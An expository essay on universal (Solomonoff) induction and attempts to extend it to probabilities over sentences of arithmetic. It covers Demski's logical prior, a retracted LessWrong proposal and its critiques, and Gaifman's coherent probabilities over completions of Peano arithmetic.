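# Universal induction over logical sentences, and the difficulty of making decisions with it

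## Background: predicting sequences and being uncertain about theorems

Universal induction is a mathematical theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It reduces learning from experience to assigning a probability to each possible continuation of a string of 0s and 1s. Solomonoff proposed considering every pattern that a computer program could produce, keeping those that agree with the data so far, and giving more weight to those with shorter programs. The forecasts converge on the true probabilities whenever a computable process generates the data, but no computer can carry out the method exactly.

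A related problem is uncertainty about mathematics. Anyone who accepts the usual axioms of arithmetic has in a sense accepted all their consequences, but may not know whether there are infinitely many twin primes or what the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is. People can bet sensibly on such questions, but ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for uncertainty about the consequences of axioms one already accepts. Several researchers have therefore tried to extend Solomonoff's idea to the sentences of formal logic, and then to base decisions on the resulting probabilities.

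### The universal mixture

Take a universal machine U, that is, a computer that can imitate any other computer once it has the right code. U reads its input bit by bit and prints output bits that it never erases. Write ℓ(p) for the length of a program p in bits. The universal mixture M gives a finite string x the value

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum runs over the minimal programs p whose output begins with x. (A program is minimal if cutting bits off its end would spoil that output. Without this condition the sum would count the same program over and over with different padding.) To predict, one divides: the probability that the bit b comes after x is M(xb)/M(x).

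The powers of two come from choosing the program's bits by coin flips. A particular ten-bit program turns up with probability 2^(−10), so M(x) is the probability that U, run on random bits, prints something that starts with x. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, derive the same sum from indifference, by giving equal weight to all programs of some very large fixed length. The preference for simplicity then follows because a short program can be extended to the full length in many more ways than a long one.

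M sums over infinitely many programs, but three hypotheses are enough to show how it works. Let "all zeros" have weight 1/4, the alternating sequence "0101..." weight 1/8, and a fair coin weight 1/8. Suppose the data begin with "00".

| Hypothesis | Starting weight | Probability it gives to "00" | Product | Posterior after "00" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 1/4 | 1 | 8/32 | 8/9 |
| 0101... | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
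| Fair coin | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/32 | 1/9 |

The posterior of a hypothesis, its weight after the data are seen, is its product divided by the total of 9/32. The probability that the next bit is 0 is therefore 8/9 + (1/9 × 1/2) = 17/18, up from 9/14 after a single 0. After ten zeros, the coin's posterior is down to 1/2049. The starting weights add up to only one half, but dividing by the total corrects for this. If a 1 follows the "00", only the coin keeps any weight, and the mixture gives every later bit a probability of one half, even if the string continues as 001001001. A mixture can learn only the patterns it contains, which is the reason for including all the computable ones.

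The property that makes this work is dominance. In the example, the mixture never gives a string less than a quarter of what "all zeros" gives it. In general P dominates Q if P(x) is at least some fixed positive constant times Q(x) for every x. Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, states the property for M: for every computable probability measure μ,

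M(x) ≥ c · 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x) for all x,

where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes μ, and c is a constant that depends on neither x nor μ.

M is a semimeasure rather than a probability measure, which means that it may lose probability as the string grows. Some programs print x and then halt, or run forever without printing anything more. Their weight goes to neither x0 nor x1, so M(x0) + M(x1) is strictly less than M(x). Rescaling M can turn it into a true measure, but the result loses M's one-sided computability, discussed below.

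### What "universal" promises

Suppose a computable measure μ generates the data. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the squared gaps between M's probabilities and the true ones, added up over all time steps and averaged over the sequences that μ may produce, come to no more than

½ · K(μ) · ln 2 + O(1),

where O(1) stands for a constant that does not grow with the data. An infinite sum of squares can only be finite if the terms shrink to zero, so with μ-probability 1 the forecasts converge.

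When the sequence is deterministic, the proof takes a few lines, which Hutter gives in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007). Suppose a program of k bits prints the whole sequence, and let a be the probability that M gives, at some step, to the bit that actually comes. For any a between 0 and 1, (1 − a)² ≤ −½ ln a. The probabilities over the first n steps multiply to M(x), where x is the first n bits, so summing the right-hand side over those steps gives −½ ln M(x). The k-bit program alone contributes at least 2^(−k) to M(x), so the total squared error is at most ½ · k · ln 2, however large n is. For a 100-bit program this is about 34.7, so M gives the correct bit a probability below 0.9 at most 3,465 times in the entire infinite sequence. As Hutter points out, the bound does not determine when these bad forecasts happen, and one may follow a million good ones.

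There are two ways to understand the word "universal" here, which Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, keeps apart. A predictor is universally reliable if it does well whatever source produces the data. It is universally optimal if, whatever the data, it does not much worse than any other possible method. M is reliable for computable sources only, and nothing guarantees that nature is one. Optimality needs no assumption about the source. Charge each predictor, at every step, minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that it gave to the bit that came. Dominance then implies that M's total charge exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most K(μ) bits plus a constant, on every string, where μ is the measure behind the rival's forecasts. (In the small mixture above, the excess over "all zeros" is never more than two bits.)

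The constants depend on the choice of universal machine U, because program length does. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that for any string, some universal machine has a one-bit program for it. They consider this a problem only for contrived machines and assume a "natural" one, though they grant that nobody has rigorously defined "natural". Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, takes the problem more seriously, because two choices of U can give a particular string probabilities that differ by an arbitrarily large factor. He also doubts that simplicity deserves the credit it gets. The convergence proof uses dominance, and any mixture that gives positive weight to every hypothesis in the class has this property. Favoring short programs affects how large the constant is for each source. His argument seems right, and it means that the theorem supports Occam's razor less strongly than advocates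 of the theory tend to suggest.

### Why no computer can be a universal predictor

We can approximate M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and adding a program's weight to a running total whenever it prints a string beginning with x. The total never decreases, and it converges to M(x). Functions that can be approximated this way are called lower semicomputable. The procedure gives no estimate of the remaining error, because a program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may still print x later.

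Forecasts are harder to approximate than M itself, because M(x0)/M(x) is a ratio of two totals that rise as they are computed, and the ratio can rise or fall. Sterkenburg shows that M's forecasts are not lower semicomputable. They are limit computable, which means that a program's successive guesses converge to them, but a guess may be further off than the one before.

No computable predictor is universal, as the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 in a critique of Rudolf Carnap's attempt at a formal logic of confirmation. Suppose p is a computable predictor. We can build a sequence by repeatedly computing p's forecast from the bits so far and choosing a next bit to which p gives probability at most one half. Since p is computable, so is the sequence. Yet p never converges on it and has a log loss of at least one bit at every step, whereas a predictor written for that sequence has zero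 loss. So p is neither reliable for all computable sequences nor optimal among computable predictors.

Putnam's construction does not apply to M because M belongs to a wider class than the computable semimeasures, the lower semicomputable ones. In Hutter's classification, M dominates every other member of this class, but no semimeasure that one can compute to any desired accuracy dominates even all the computable measures. The still wider class of limit-computable semimeasures has no member that dominates the rest, and Putnam's construction applies again there.

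Sterkenburg concludes that there can be no universal prediction method. Defenders of M reply that one can at least approximate it, and Rathmanner and Hutter go so far as to say that, through Solomonoff, one can argue that the problem of formalising optimal induction is solved. But a forecaster has to stop approximating at some point and announce a number. If a computable rule determines when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor and fails on Putnam's sequence. If no computable rule does, the forecaster still has no computable way to predict with M. It is hard to see a way around this dilemma. M remains useful as a standard of comparison, which is how most of the work on logical sentences uses it, but it is not a procedure for making predictions.

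### Sentences, proofs and completions

Putnam's disagreement with Carnap was about sentences as much as sequences. Putnam wanted an inductive logic whose language could express all of empirical science and whose probabilities were in some sense accessible. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) apply these two demands to the language of arithmetic and find that they are in tension. Understanding why requires a few notions from logic.

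The language of arithmetic has symbols for zero, the successor function ("plus one"), addition and multiplication, as well as variables, "and", "not", "for every" and "there is". A sentence is a formula with no free variables. For example, "for every x there is a prime larger than x" is a sentence, but "x > 3" is not, because its truth depends on x. A model is a structure that gives the symbols a meaning, so every sentence is either true or false in it. The standard model consists of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on.

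Peano arithmetic (PA) is the usual set of axioms for the natural numbers. It consists of basic rules for successor, addition and multiplication, together with an induction axiom for each formula F: if F holds for 0, and holds for n + 1 whenever it holds for n, then F holds for every number. Numbers can encode programs and their runs, so "program q outputs 0" can be translated into a sentence of arithmetic. If a program finishes, PA proves what it outputs, because a proof can retrace the run step by step.

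A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. A machine can check proofs, so it can list all theorems of PA by going through every finite text in order of length and printing the last line of each correct proof. In other words, the set of theorems is computably enumerable.

Deciding whether a sentence is a theorem is harder than listing the theorems. Sterkenburg recalls that David Hilbert asked in 1928 whether a mechanical procedure could settle any mathematical statement, and that Alan Turing made the idea of such a procedure exact with his machines of 1936. The answer is no, and for PA the reason closely resembles Putnam's argument. Suppose a program D could determine, for every sentence, whether PA proves it. Let q be a program that runs D on the sentence "q outputs 0" (a program can refer to its own code by a standard trick)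 and then does the opposite of what D predicts. If D returns yes, q outputs 1. PA then proves that q outputs 0 and also, by retracing the run, that q outputs 1, so PA is inconsistent. If D returns no, q outputs 0, and PA proves this, so D was wrong. D therefore cannot exist if PA is consistent. This means that someone waiting for a sentence to appear in the list of theorems cannot, in general, be sure that it never will.

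If PA is consistent, Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that for some sentences, neither the sentence nor its negation appears in the list. We can add either one to PA without contradiction. We can then go through every sentence in the language, adding it if it is consistent with what we have so far and adding its negation otherwise. The result is a completion of PA, meaning a consistent set of sentences that extends PA and contains either each sentence or its negation. The sentences true in the standard model form one completion, and there are infinitely many others. None of them is computable, since a program that computed one could replace D in the argument above and lead to the same contradiction. Once we fix a numbering of all sentences, we can write a completion as an infinite string of bits, with a 1 for each sentence it contains and a 0 for each it rejects.

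### Facts that are settled but unknown

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical computer with one input wire and one output wire, running an algorithm that the observer knows. The observer may be unsure of the output because the input was determined by a coin toss that nobody saw. This is empirical uncertainty, and no amount of thought will remove it. If the computer instead calculates whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even, and the observer has not done the calculation, the uncertainty is logical. It concerns what follows from things the observer already accepts, so thinking can reduce it without any new observation of the world.

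Standard probability theory can describe uncertainty about the coin, but not about a digit of pi. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Given the axioms, "1 + 1 = 2" then implies that the digit is a 7, so this claim must be at least as probable as "1 + 1 = 2". It must therefore have probability 1, and the claims for the nine other digits probability 0, even before anyone has calculated the digit. The same reasoning gives every theorem probability 1, however long its shortest proof. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience.

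M does not relax the requirement. Given the digits of pi in binary code, M soon predicts them with near certainty, because a fairly short program prints them and the sum defining M includes that program's full output, however long the program takes to run. M therefore does not model the uncertainty of a person who has the same program but has not run it.

Garrabrant and colleagues trace awareness of the problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950, and Ian Hacking took it up in 1967. The classical defence of the probability axioms is the Dutch book argument, which says that anyone whose betting odds violate the axioms will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But a bookmaker who has computed the digit can do this to anyone who has not. If he has found that the digit is a 7, he can buy a ten-cent ticket that pays a dollar if it is a 7, and he wins in every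 logically possible case. Losing this bet shows only that the bettor has not finished a calculation, which is hardly a failure of rationality. Hacking therefore looked for weaker conditions, under which a reasoner has to respect an implication only after proving it.

Daniel Garber came to the subject in 1983 from the history of science. Astronomers had known about the anomalous drift in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it with general relativity, yet physicists still counted it as strong evidence for the theory. On the standard account it could not be evidence, because a fact that already has probability 1 cannot raise the probability of anything. Clark Glymour had raised this difficulty in 1980, and Garber named it the problem of old evidence. A natural diagnosis is that the support came from discovering that the theory entails the drift, which a logically omniscient reasoner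 would already know. Garber suggested that solving the problem of logical omniscience would help here too. Ellery Eells later found faults in both Garber's arguments and Hacking's solution.

Hacking's repair lets a reasoner be unsure but doesn't determine how unsure it should be. If a reasoner has no quick way to compute a distant digit of pi, 10% for each of the ten possibilities looks like the only sensible answer. Yet the rule "respect an implication once you have proved it" doesn't exclude assigning 99% to a 9 for no reason. A theory of logical uncertainty has to supply the probabilities and let them change as the calculation proceeds. Coherent probabilities on sentences, which obey all of logic at once, can at best describe the end of this process. Garrabrant and colleagues proposed logical induction as a criterion for the probabilities before that point.

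## Why a sequence predictor cannot simply be fed the truth values of sentences

A completion of PA can be written as an infinite string of bits, where bit N is 1 if sentence N is true and 0 if it is false, so there is an obvious way to get probabilities for sentences from M. We search through all the proofs of PA in order of length, updating M on "bit N is 1" when we prove sentence N and on "bit N is 0" when we refute it. The probability of any other sentence is then the updated probability that its bit is 1.

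M can be updated on bits in any order. To find the probability that bit 7 is 1, we add up M(x) over the 64 strings of seven bits that end in 1. To find how likely bit 9 is to be 1 given that bit 7 is, we add up M(x) over the nine-bit strings with a 1 in both places, and divide by the total for the nine-bit strings with a 1 in place 7. (Since M loses probability as strings grow, the answer depends on the length at which we stop, so the proposal also needs a convention about that.)

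Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) described this idea in order to reject it. In *Using the universal prior for logical uncertainty (retracted)* (2018), cousin_it, a pseudonymous contributor to the forum LessWrong, defended the idea and then withdrew the defence. Some of the objections are much stronger than others, and some apply to much more than M.

### Bits that stand for sentences

The definition of M doesn't take into account that the bits stand for sentences. Suppose sentence 7 is A and sentence 12 is "not A". After a proof of A, bit 7 is 1, so logically bit 12 must be 0. But M gives positive probability to every finite string, including those with a 1 in both places, so bit 12 keeps some probability of being 1 until the proof search refutes sentence 12 separately. Demski wanted every consequence of the accepted sentences to have probability 1. A reasoner with limited time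 can't be expected to achieve this, as the example of the digits of pi showed, but the proposal doesn't guarantee even the single step from A to the falsehood of "not A".

Demski's other problem is that a program in M prints its bits from left to right, but a proof search may settle sentence 40 long before sentence 3. PA may also leave sentence 3 open. No program can determine in general which sentences are open, so a program that waits for a proof or refutation of sentence 3 may wait forever, and one that doesn't wait has to guess the truth value.

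He therefore considered mixtures of programs that print pairs (location, bit) in any order, where the pair (40, 1) sets bit 40 to 1. Such a mixture needs a rule for programs that print (40, 1) and later (40, 0), and Demski compared three:

- In M′₁ the earliest pair for a location counts, so bit 40 stays 1.
- In M′₂ a program that contradicts itself drops out of the mixture altogether.
- In M′₃ the latest pair counts, so bit 40 becomes 0. A program that keeps changing bit 40 forever contributes nothing to the probability of that bit.

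M′₁ dominates M, because a program can print its pairs in numerical order. M′₂ dominates M′₁, because we can wrap any program in a filter that blocks a second pair for the same location. M′₃ dominates M′₂, because a program can imitate dropping out by printing conflicting pairs for every location forever. Demski conjectured that none of these relations holds in reverse, but did not prove it. A serious drawback of M′₃ is that no program can even approximate it.

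Printing pairs solves the problem of order. A short program can search the proofs of PA and print (N, 1) for each sentence it proves and (N, 0) for each one it refutes. If PA is consistent, this program never contradicts itself or any truth value that the proof search settles. But it prints nothing about the sentences that PA leaves open, and the mixture also contains all the programs that violate logic. Demski concluded that M′₁, M′₂ and M′₃ are better understood as alternative priors for sequences than as probabilities over theories. He instead built logical consistency into the prior, using a method described in a later section.

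### A proposal and its retraction

In February 2018 cousin_it suggested that Demski's problems might not be real. Every provable sentence eventually gets probability 1, because the proof search reaches it. cousin_it also expected M to learn any computable regularity in the bits, and therefore to predict provable sentences long before the search reached them. For example, if A and "A implies B" are both provable, then so is B. cousin_it argued that M would learn this from examples and apply it to sentences whose proofs are too long for anyone to find. cousin_it did not much care what probability M gave to sentences that PA leaves open, such as the one stating that PA is consistent.

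Vanessa Kosoy asked in the comments which theorem this relied on. The closest one she knew of is about predicting a bit after seeing all the bits before it. As far as she knew, nobody had proved that M gives the same probability to two future bits that a computable rule makes equal. Relations between unsettled sentences are of this kind. Then cousin_it marked the post as retracted.

A hypothesis's posterior need not rise to 1, even if its prior probability is positive and the data agree with it forever. cousin_it had made the natural mistake of assuming that it must. One counterexample is a mixture that gives weight 1/2 to "even bits are 0, odd bits are random" and weight 1/2 to "odd bits are 0, even bits are random", and is fed zeros from position 1.

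| Position | Weight of "even bits are 0" | Weight of "odd bits are 0" | Forecast that the bit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The cycle repeats forever. However many even bits have been 0, the predicted probability that the next one is 0 remains 2/3, although the claim that all even bits are 0 began with probability 1/2 and has never failed. Each hypothesis predicts half of the bits with certainty and assigns probability 1/2 to each of the others, so neither becomes permanently more probable than the other.

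This shows a fault of Bayesian mixtures in general, but doesn't prove that M has it. The mixture gives 2n zeros a probability of 2^(−n), which approaches zero as n grows, whereas M includes a short program that prints only zeros and soon outweighs both hypotheses. M can have this problem only on data that no program predicts completely.

cousin_it went on to give a version that works against any predictor P. Take a sequence whose even bits are all 1 and whose odd bits are always the ones that P considers less likely. Let H be a hypothesis that gives every odd bit correctly and treats the even bits as coin tosses, and mix P and H equally. At each odd bit, the weight of H relative to P at least doubles. At each even bit it at most halves. Just before an even bit, H therefore has at least two thirds of the weight, and the mixture's forecast of a 1 cannot exceed 2/3, even if P on its own is certain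 of it.

Scott Garrabrant, the first author of *Logical Induction*, pointed out in the same discussion that a hypothesis can do active harm. It can gain trust on some bits and spend it on others. Suppose all the rival hypotheses know that the even bits are 1 but can only guess at the odd bits, while H knows the odd bits too. The weight of H relative to the rest doubles at every odd bit. Once it is 100 times that of all the others together, let H give the next even bit only a 10% chance of being 1. The mixture's forecast is then (100 × 0.1 + 1)/101, or about 11%. The bit is 1 as always, and the ratio drops from 100 to 10. After four more odd bits it is 160, if H has followed the rule on the even bits in between, and the same thing can happen again. The mixture will go badly wrong infinitely often on a pattern that a child could see. (Logical induction escapes this because a trader can bet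 on the even bits alone.)

An H that predicts the odd bits correctly must be uncomputable if those bits are, so it isn't one of M's hypotheses. Garrabrant concluded that if M does learn such patterns, it does so because of the hypotheses it happens to include, not the way it combines them. When cousin_it objected that this was a complaint against Bayesian reasoning in general, Garrabrant agreed, but only for cases where the prior assigns probability zero to the real world.

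### What M learns about part of a sequence

The theorem Kosoy had in mind comes from *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011). They considered sequences in which every even bit copies the bit before it, while the odd bits can be anything. Solomonoff's convergence theorem doesn't apply, because the odd bits need not come from a computable source. A similar problem arises in practice when a program learns to label pictures of letters. It should be able to learn the rule for the labels without a theory of where the pictures come from.

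Their answer depends on a detail that rarely matters elsewhere. Plain M can fail to learn that the even bits are copies. The normalised version, which divides by the weight that is still in play,

M_norm(b | x) = M(xb) / (M(x0) + M(x1)),

does learn it, along with every other computable deterministic pattern in part of a sequence.

Plain M fails because it loses probability as a string grows. For any n, we can build a string z by approximating M from below and, whenever M(z0) or M(z1) exceeds 2^(−n), extending z by the other bit. Every extension leaves behind more than 2^(−n) of weight, so the process stops, and then M(z0) and M(z1) are both at most 2^(−n). But M(z) is much larger, because a program needs only n to carry out the construction, and specifying n takes at most about 2 log₂ n bits. So nearly all of the weight at z belongs to programs that print nothing further. Lattimore and colleagues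 join suitable strings of this kind into an infinite sequence and then write every bit twice. At infinitely many even positions, programs that have stopped printing then hold a fixed share of M's weight, so the forecast for the copied bit falls short of 1 by a fixed amount.

The positive theorem concerns a computable rule that looks at the bits so far and either predicts the next bit or abstains. If the rule is never wrong on a given sequence and makes infinitely many predictions, M_norm's probability for the predicted bits tends to 1. The proof bounds the weight of programs that print the sequence correctly up to some point and then print the opposite of the rule's prediction. Because the rule is computable, we can detect the wrong bit as soon as it appears and cut off the output there, which turns each such program into one that prints a single finite string and halts. Let m(x) be the total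 weight of programs that print exactly x and halt. The weight of the wrong continuation is then at most a constant times its m-value. The two possible continuations have the same m-value up to a constant, since a program for one is easily changed into a program for the other. The ratio m(x)/M(x) tends to zero along every infinite sequence, a result that Lattimore and colleagues credit to unpublished work by Lempp, Miller, Ng and Turetsky. So the weight of the wrong bit becomes negligible compared with that of the right one.

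The comparison also shows that the failure of plain M is mild. Its forecast for the copied bit stays above some positive constant while its forecast for the wrong bit tends to zero, so picking the bit with the higher forecast eventually gives the right answer. Normalising has no practical drawback, since the forecasts of M and M_norm are both limit computable and neither has a stronger computability property.

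If someone fed M_norm a completion of PA, bit by bit in numerical order, it would learn the rule "if sentence n is the negation of an earlier sentence, predict the opposite of that bit", because the rule is computable. It would also learn to predict a 1 for B after a 1 for A and a 1 for "A implies B". This is a good part of what cousin_it had hoped for. But the theorem assumes that all earlier bits are known, and no proof search can supply them all.

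The theorem also assumes that the rule always decides whether to predict. "Predict 1 if sentence n is provable, and otherwise abstain" doesn't qualify, because a search for a proof that does not exist never ends. Lattimore and colleagues suspect that their theorem is false for such rules. They also left open whether M_norm learns patterns that are themselves random, such as "every even bit is 1 with probability 1/3", which is closer to what a theory of logical uncertainty needs for distant digits of pi. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, proved that a predictor with access to a reflective oracle learns such patterns, but the question remains open for M_norm.

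### Programs that fit the evidence too well

Wei Dai raised a different objection in the comments on cousin_it's post. A program could search all proofs in PA up to length 10^100 and, for each sentence in turn, print 1 if it found a proof, 0 if it found a refutation, and a random bit if it found neither. The program is short because 10^100 is quick to write down, and it agrees with every bit that any real proof search will ever settle. Its random bits never conflict with the evidence, since it prints them only for sentences about which M receives none. Dai expected the posterior to consist almost entirely of this program and variants with other length limits.

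Such a posterior is of little use. For a sentence with a proof of reasonable length, using it amounts to searching for the proof. For other sentences it gives a probability of 1/2, and the evidence does not support even that. A program that prints 0 wherever Dai's program tosses a coin, or one that prints 1, fits the settled bits equally well. Updating never changes the relative weights of these three programs, so the probability of a sentence beyond the search limit depends largely on which of them is shortest on the chosen universal machine.

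cousin_it replied that one could turn to a prior that favors fast programs, such as the speed prior, which penalises a program for its length plus the logarithm of its running time. Charlie Steiner warned that rewarding speed alone would favor a lookup table, which stores the known answers and contains nothing else. Dai had also thought of updating on a human mathematician's probability estimates instead of proofs, but feared that the posterior would end up picking out a program for that one mathematician.

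A time limit creates another problem, which Garrabrant (2015) encountered in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*. His algorithm predicts bits of the output of a slow machine E. It computes as many early bits of E as it has time for, draws random programs (with short ones more likely) until one reproduces all those bits fast enough, and uses that program to guess the target bit. The hope was that programs chosen this way would give sensible probabilities for bits there was no time to compute.

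In a follow-up post, Garrabrant gave an example where they don't. Let f(n) be a bit that takes 2^n steps to compute, and that no faster method can predict better than it could predict a coin that lands 1 with probability 1/3. Let E(2k) = f(2k), and let E(2k+1) be 1 if exactly one of f(2k+1) and f(10^k) is 1. Programs may spend about n² steps on bit n. For large k, the right probability for E(2k+1) is 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. E(10^k) equals f(10^k), so its right probability is 1/3.

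By the time a program reaches bit 10^k, however, it has already guessed E(2k+1) and has enough time to compute f(2k+1). Together, the guess and f(2k+1) imply a value for f(10^k). A program that prints any other value must have got one of the two bits wrong, while a program that prints the implied value gets both right whenever its first guess was right. The sampling keeps the programs that get everything right, so those that print the implied value come to dominate. They print 1 at position 10^k with probability 4/9 if f(2k+1) is 0 and 5/9 if it is 1, so the forecast never settles on 1/3.

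The method fails because it scores each program on all its answers, including early guesses. Garrabrant believed that any method that samples programs by simplicity and number of correct answers must fail in a similar way, though he published no complete proof. If he is right, making the universal mixture computable by brute force does not produce a theory of logical uncertainty, because the mixture then favors programs that stay consistent with guesses they made with less computing time.

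### Completions of PA have probability zero

The remaining objection is a theorem that Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare proved in 1972. When the universal machine behind M is given coin flips as input, the probability that it prints an entire infinite completion of PA is zero.

This doesn't follow merely from the fact that no completion of PA is computable. Coin flips also produce uncomputable sequences. *Forbidden Information* (Levin, 2013) mentions an artificial theory that, like PA, has no computable completion, but choosing one axiom at random from each pair in a computable list completes it with probability 99%. PA is different because its sentences can describe computations, including computations that approximate M.

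Bienvenu and Porter (2014) give a short proof in *Deep $\Pi^0_1$ Classes* and credit the idea to Levin and Frank Stephan. Translated into sentences of arithmetic, the proof starts by fixing a number k and writing 2^(k+1) programs q₁, q₂, and so on, each with access to the code of all the others. Let Sᵢ be the sentence "qᵢ outputs 1", and choose N large enough that the first N bits of a completion of PA include the bits for all these sentences. If qᵢ halts, PA proves or refutes Sᵢ, so every completion must have the corresponding bit.

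The programs run one after another, and each qᵢ approximates M from below on all the N-bit strings that agree with the outputs so far. If the total weight of these strings ever reaches 2^(−k), qᵢ divides them into those with a 1 for Sᵢ and those with a 0, and outputs the bit that rules out the heavier group. This eliminates strings with a total weight of at least 2^(−k−1).

For k = 3, there are sixteen programs, and each one that finishes eliminates strings with a total weight of at least 1/16. They can't all finish, because the N-bit strings together weigh less than 1. So some program runs forever, which can happen only if the remaining strings never reach a total weight of 1/8. These strings include the N-bit beginnings of all completions. In general, the N-bit beginnings of completions have a total weight below 2^(−k), and since k can be as large as we like, the completions have probability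 zero. Because N can be computed from k, the weight also falls at a computable rate. Bienvenu and Porter call a set of sequences with this property deep.

Levin gives a quicker proof using two older theorems. Stephan showed that a typical sequence of coin flips (one that passes every computable test of randomness, as almost all do) can compute a completion of PA only if it can solve the halting problem, that is, determine which programs eventually stop. De Leeuw, Moore, Shannon and Shapiro showed that if randomised computation produces a particular sequence with positive probability, that sequence is computable. The solution to the halting problem is not computable, so randomised computation produces it, and therefore a completion of PA, with probability zero.

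The longer proof has the advantage of using only bits that PA settles, so it also applies to every sequence that has a 1 for each theorem and a 0 for each refutable sentence, whatever its other bits are. M assigns probability zero to the set of all these sequences, which are exactly the ones that survive every update in the original proposal.

Each update is still well defined, because any finite set of settled bits has positive probability. But the probability of the accumulated evidence shrinks to zero as the proof search goes on. M's error bound for computable sequences depends on a positive lower bound on M(x), and there is no such bound when we condition on ever more theorems of PA. The forecasts are ratios of two numbers that both go to zero, and M's convergence theorem does not guarantee that they settle on the sentences that PA leaves open. They may still behave well, but M meets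 Garrabrant's condition for trouble, which is that the prior gives the truth probability zero. We also cannot repair M by discarding every sequence that violates logic and rescaling the rest, because the rest has probability zero and rescaling would mean dividing by zero.

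## Probabilities that respect logic, and how computable they can be

M gives the completions of PA a total probability of zero. The obvious alternative is to put all the probability on completions from the start, and logicians knew how to do this long before anyone thought of updating M on theorems. Haim Gaifman published the basic theory in *Concerning Measures in First Order Calculi* (1964), and Dana Scott and Peter Krauss extended it to languages with infinitely long sentences in 1966. These probabilities obey every law of logic, but no program can compute them. Those that also let observed cases confirm general laws are much harder to compute than M.

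### Coherent probabilities are measures over completions

An assignment P of probabilities to sentences is coherent over PA if it meets two conditions:

- If PA proves A, then P(A) = 1.
- If PA proves that A and B are not both true, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

The other familiar laws follow. PA proves that exactly one of A and "not A" is true, so P(A) + P(not A) = 1. If PA proves that A implies B, then it also proves that A and "not B" can't both be true, so P(A) + P(not B) = P(A or not B) ≤ 1. Since P(not B) = 1 − P(B), it follows that P(A) ≤ P(B). *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) starts from a slightly different list, which includes the rule P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B) for splitting a sentence into cases.

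For an example we need sentences that PA leaves open. Let Con(PA) be the sentence "no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA", which states that PA is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that PA cannot prove Con(PA) if PA is consistent. PA cannot refute it either, assuming that PA proves only true sentences. Let Con⁺ be the sentence that PA stays consistent when we add Con(PA) as an axiom. Con⁺ implies Con(PA), so one of the four combinations must have probability 0, but coherence leaves the other three free. One possible choice is:

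| Con(PA) | Con⁺ | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.6 |
| true | false | 0.3 |
| false | true | 0 |
| false | false | 0.1 |

Here Con(PA) has probability 0.9 and Con⁺ has probability 0.6. If the reasoner accepts Con(PA), the last row is ruled out, and the probability of Con⁺ rises to 0.6/0.9 = 2/3.

We can split each row again by a third sentence, then by a fourth, and so on through all the sentences of arithmetic. This produces a tree in which the probabilities of the two branches at each split add up to the probability of the branch they came from. The tree determines a probability measure over its infinite paths, just as the rule "each toss is fair" determines a measure over infinite sequences of coin tosses. Each path assigns true or false to every sentence. If a path contradicts PA, the proof of the contradiction uses only finitely many of the path's sentences, so the path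 runs through a branch with probability 0. There are only countably many such branches, so the contradictory paths together have probability 0, and all the probability lies on completions of PA.

Conversely, given any probability measure over completions, let P(A) be the probability that a completion drawn from it contains A. Then P is coherent, because every completion contains the theorems and none contains two sentences that exclude each other. A coherent assignment is therefore the same thing as a probability measure over completions. Yuan states the theorem in terms of models and believes it is due to Gaifman. The two versions agree if we treat all models that satisfy the same sentences as one, since they correspond to a single completion.

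As Yuan explains, this kind of probability expresses uncertainty about which model of PA is the "true" natural numbers. It can't express uncertainty about a digit of pi, because the digits are the same in every completion.

### The Gaifman condition

Some completions of PA contain the negation of Con(PA), which says that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1. They also contain "k does not code a proof of 0 = 1" for each ordinary number k, since PA proves each of these sentences by a finite calculation. This isn't a logical contradiction, because a proof can use only finitely many values of k. In a model of such a completion, an element that satisfies "codes a proof of 0 = 1" is a "non-standard number", which comes after all the ordinary numbers.

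Gaifman's condition excludes such cases. For every property F that the language can express,

P(some number has F) = lim P(F(0) or F(1) or ... or F(n)),

where the limit is taken as n grows. An equivalent form is that the probability of "every number has F" is the limit of P(F(0) and ... and F(n)). In the case of Con(PA), F(k) is "k does not code a proof of 0 = 1". Every finite conjunction of these is a theorem with probability 1, so the condition forces P(Con(PA)) = 1. Coherence alone allows any value between 0 and 1, because we can mix a completion that contains Con(PA) with one that contains its negation in any proportion.

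The main reason to want the condition is that it lets observed instances confirm a universal law. A law implies its instances, so by the definition of conditional probability

P(every number has F | F(0), ..., F(n)) = P(every number has F) / P(F(0) and ... and F(n)).

Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues (2012) point out in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* that this ratio tends to 1 exactly when the law has positive probability and the denominator tends to the numerator. If the law has probability 0.3 but the denominator tends to 0.6, the probability of the law never exceeds one half, however many instances turn out true. The other 0.3 is the probability of models in which all the ordinary numbers have F but some non-standard number doesn't.

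Confirmation can also fail completely. Hutter and colleagues describe a model that extends the ordinary numbers with a chain of non-standard ones that is endless in both directions. In this model, a predicate B is true of everything except one element of the chain. A reasoner certain of this model gives B(n) probability 1 for every ordinary n, but gives "every number has B" probability 0.

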